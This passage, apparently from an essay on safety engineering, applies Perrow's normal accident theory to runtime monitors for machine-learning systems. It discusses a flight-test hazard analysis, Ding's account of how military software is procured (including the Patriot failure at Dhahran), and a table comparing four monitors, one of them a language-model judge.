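The safeguards account for 16 of these 20 unsafe actions, as Perrow would expect. But these counts don't measure how often each action happens or how serious it is, so failing to record test data counts the same as flying into the other aircraft. The filter's list is also long partly because the team examined the filter closely.

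In one of the filter's scenarios, no part fails. The filter accounts for the distance to the lead aircraft but not the turbulent wake behind it, so a command that keeps the aircraft safely apart could steer the following one into the wake for long enough to make it lose control. Hobbs and colleagues left this danger to the safety pilot. Dulac and colleagues point out more generally that accidents can result when parts that all work correctly interact in unsafe ways.

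Another example is the envelope monitor's status signal, which shows the pilot whether the monitor has switched control. If an error made the signal show no switch when one had occurred, the pilot might not know to take the controls, and the aircraft could start to go out of control. The valve light misled operators at Three Mile Island in much the same way.

The two automatic safeguards can also interfere with each other. A hard turn to avoid a collision might exceed one of the envelope monitor's limits, and the monitor would then hand the aircraft to the pilot mid-manoeuvre. The team therefore required the filter to work within those limits.

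The study also lists 14 "common cause scenarios", its term for conditions known in advance that could lead to a hazard, such as icing, a distracted pilot or an attacker taking control of the aircraft. The list covers the whole flight test, and the team doesn't assign any scenario to the filter or the envelope monitor in particular. But three would clearly affect both: loss of GPS, loss of data and loss of sensing. The network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the pilot all receive the same position reports, so an error in those reports could mislead all of them.

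The filter is supposed to check whether the reports are reasonable, but a believable error could pass. The remaining independent check is the pilot's view through the window, which Hobbs and colleagues expect the crew to compare with the instruments. This design therefore still depends on a person to diagnose a wrong position.

### Fixing the safeguards with more parts

The team's 16 requirements for the filter resemble the remedies that Hagen complained about. Five call for another alert to the pilot or the test engineer, two allow designers to duplicate the filter's calculation or its output, and none removes a part.

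The team wants to prevent late signals by keeping the network, the aircraft, the filter, the envelope monitor and the control switch synchronised, for example with a shared clock. That would make timing errors less likely, but it would also give all five components a new common cause of failure.

The analysis also led the team to add six signals to the design. Two show the crew what the network and the switch are doing, two let the crew change settings, and two record data for later study. These signals add parts to the system, but some may make it less complex in Perrow's sense. With a correct display, for example, the crew can see who is flying instead of having to infer it.

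The study therefore partly supports each side. Perrow's critics can point out that a careful analysis found these dangers before anyone built the system, and that engineers can prevent many of them. Dulac and colleagues claim only that such an analysis can rule out whole classes of accidents, not that it can predict every one.

Perrow can answer that the list contains only what the analysts thought of. His book describes a fire on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which had scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. When a trained crew opened a door to fight the fire, explosions drove them back. They assumed burning oil was producing explosive gas, and gave up that part of the ship. The explosions actually came from three nearly empty gas tanks, stored just inside the door, which had burst in the heat. Perrow doubts that a rule about storing the tanks elsewhere would have helped much,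 since nobody knows where the next fire will be.

The flight test was also an easier case than most uses of a perception network. Hobbs and colleagues assumed daylight, clear weather, preplanned manoeuvres and no enemy, and their network receives aircraft positions instead of images. They describe their appendix of unsafe actions as work in progress and leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms for designers to set.

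### Causes that come before the operator

Perrow and his critics mostly discuss systems already in use. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that the causes of military software accidents often lie years earlier, in how armed forces buy software and how contractors write it. Contractors usually follow a "waterfall" process, in which they write the requirements, design, build and test the software in that order. The people who will operate it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites, 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that matter for safety are made during concept development.

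Ding's clearest example is a Patriot battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War. The missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, because people understood the cause and had a remedy.

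That test would exclude Three Mile Island too. After the Davis-Besse incident in 1977, engineers at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that operators might cut off the emergency water too soon. The warning moved slowly through the company, which sent it to other plants only after the accident. Perrow knew this and still called the accident normal, because he thought people recognise the important warning only afterwards. Whether Dhahran was a normal accident may therefore depend partly on the definition. Ding's practical point holds either way, because closer contact between the programmers and the crews could have revealed how long the crews ran their computers.

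Ding supports the theory with four cases. Three are accidents: the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and the 2017 collision of the USS *John McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed 10 sailors. After the collision, the Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering crews trained on older equipment. The fourth case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where software performed well after its developers had repeatedly revised it with its users. One success is weak evidence that developing software this way prevents accidents. The theory is also compatible with Perrow's, since an early design decision can produce the confusing interactions that crews face later. Hawley called both Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, but he also told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could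 change its settings, which the Army fielded anyway because it had already spent the money.

For runtime monitors, Ding's argument shifts attention to the people who set the threshold, choose the fallback action and design the display. Early on, operators could tell engineers which alarms they would ignore and how much time they have. But with frequent revision, engineers have to retest an imperfect monitor with each new version of the network, a drawback Ding doesn't discuss.

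### Four monitors compared

The table applies Perrow's ideas to four monitors. Entries marked with an asterisk, including all those on coupling, are inferences from the monitor's design. The other entries are based on its developers' descriptions or tests.

| Monitor | Effect on coupling | What people can see | Human understanding needed during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16 | Looser: a pilot's blackout no longer leads straight to a crash* | A manoeuvre that pilots recognise from training | None during the recovery |
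| Collins's monitors on the taxiing aircraft | Mixed: slowing down gains time, but the position estimates depend on one another* | An estimated distance from the centreline, with no cause for the network's error* | None to slow or stop the aircraft |
| Learned detector of unfamiliar images | Unchanged if it only raises an alarm, tighter if the alarm also applies the brakes* | A strangeness score with no cause | High, unless one response is safe whatever the cause* |
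| Language-model judge that compares a car's stated reason with its path | Little changed, because most judges answer too slowly to stop the car* | A score and sometimes a written reason, which may be a guess | High, because someone must decide whether the reason or the path is wrong* |

The entry for ground collision avoidance is the most debatable. The recovery is very tightly coupled, because it begins at almost the last possible moment and nobody has time to correct it if the stored map is wrong. It counts as loosening the system only because it stops the pilot's failure from spreading.

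The learned detector's entry depends more on the vehicle than on the detector, since a slow delivery robot could simply stop at every alarm.
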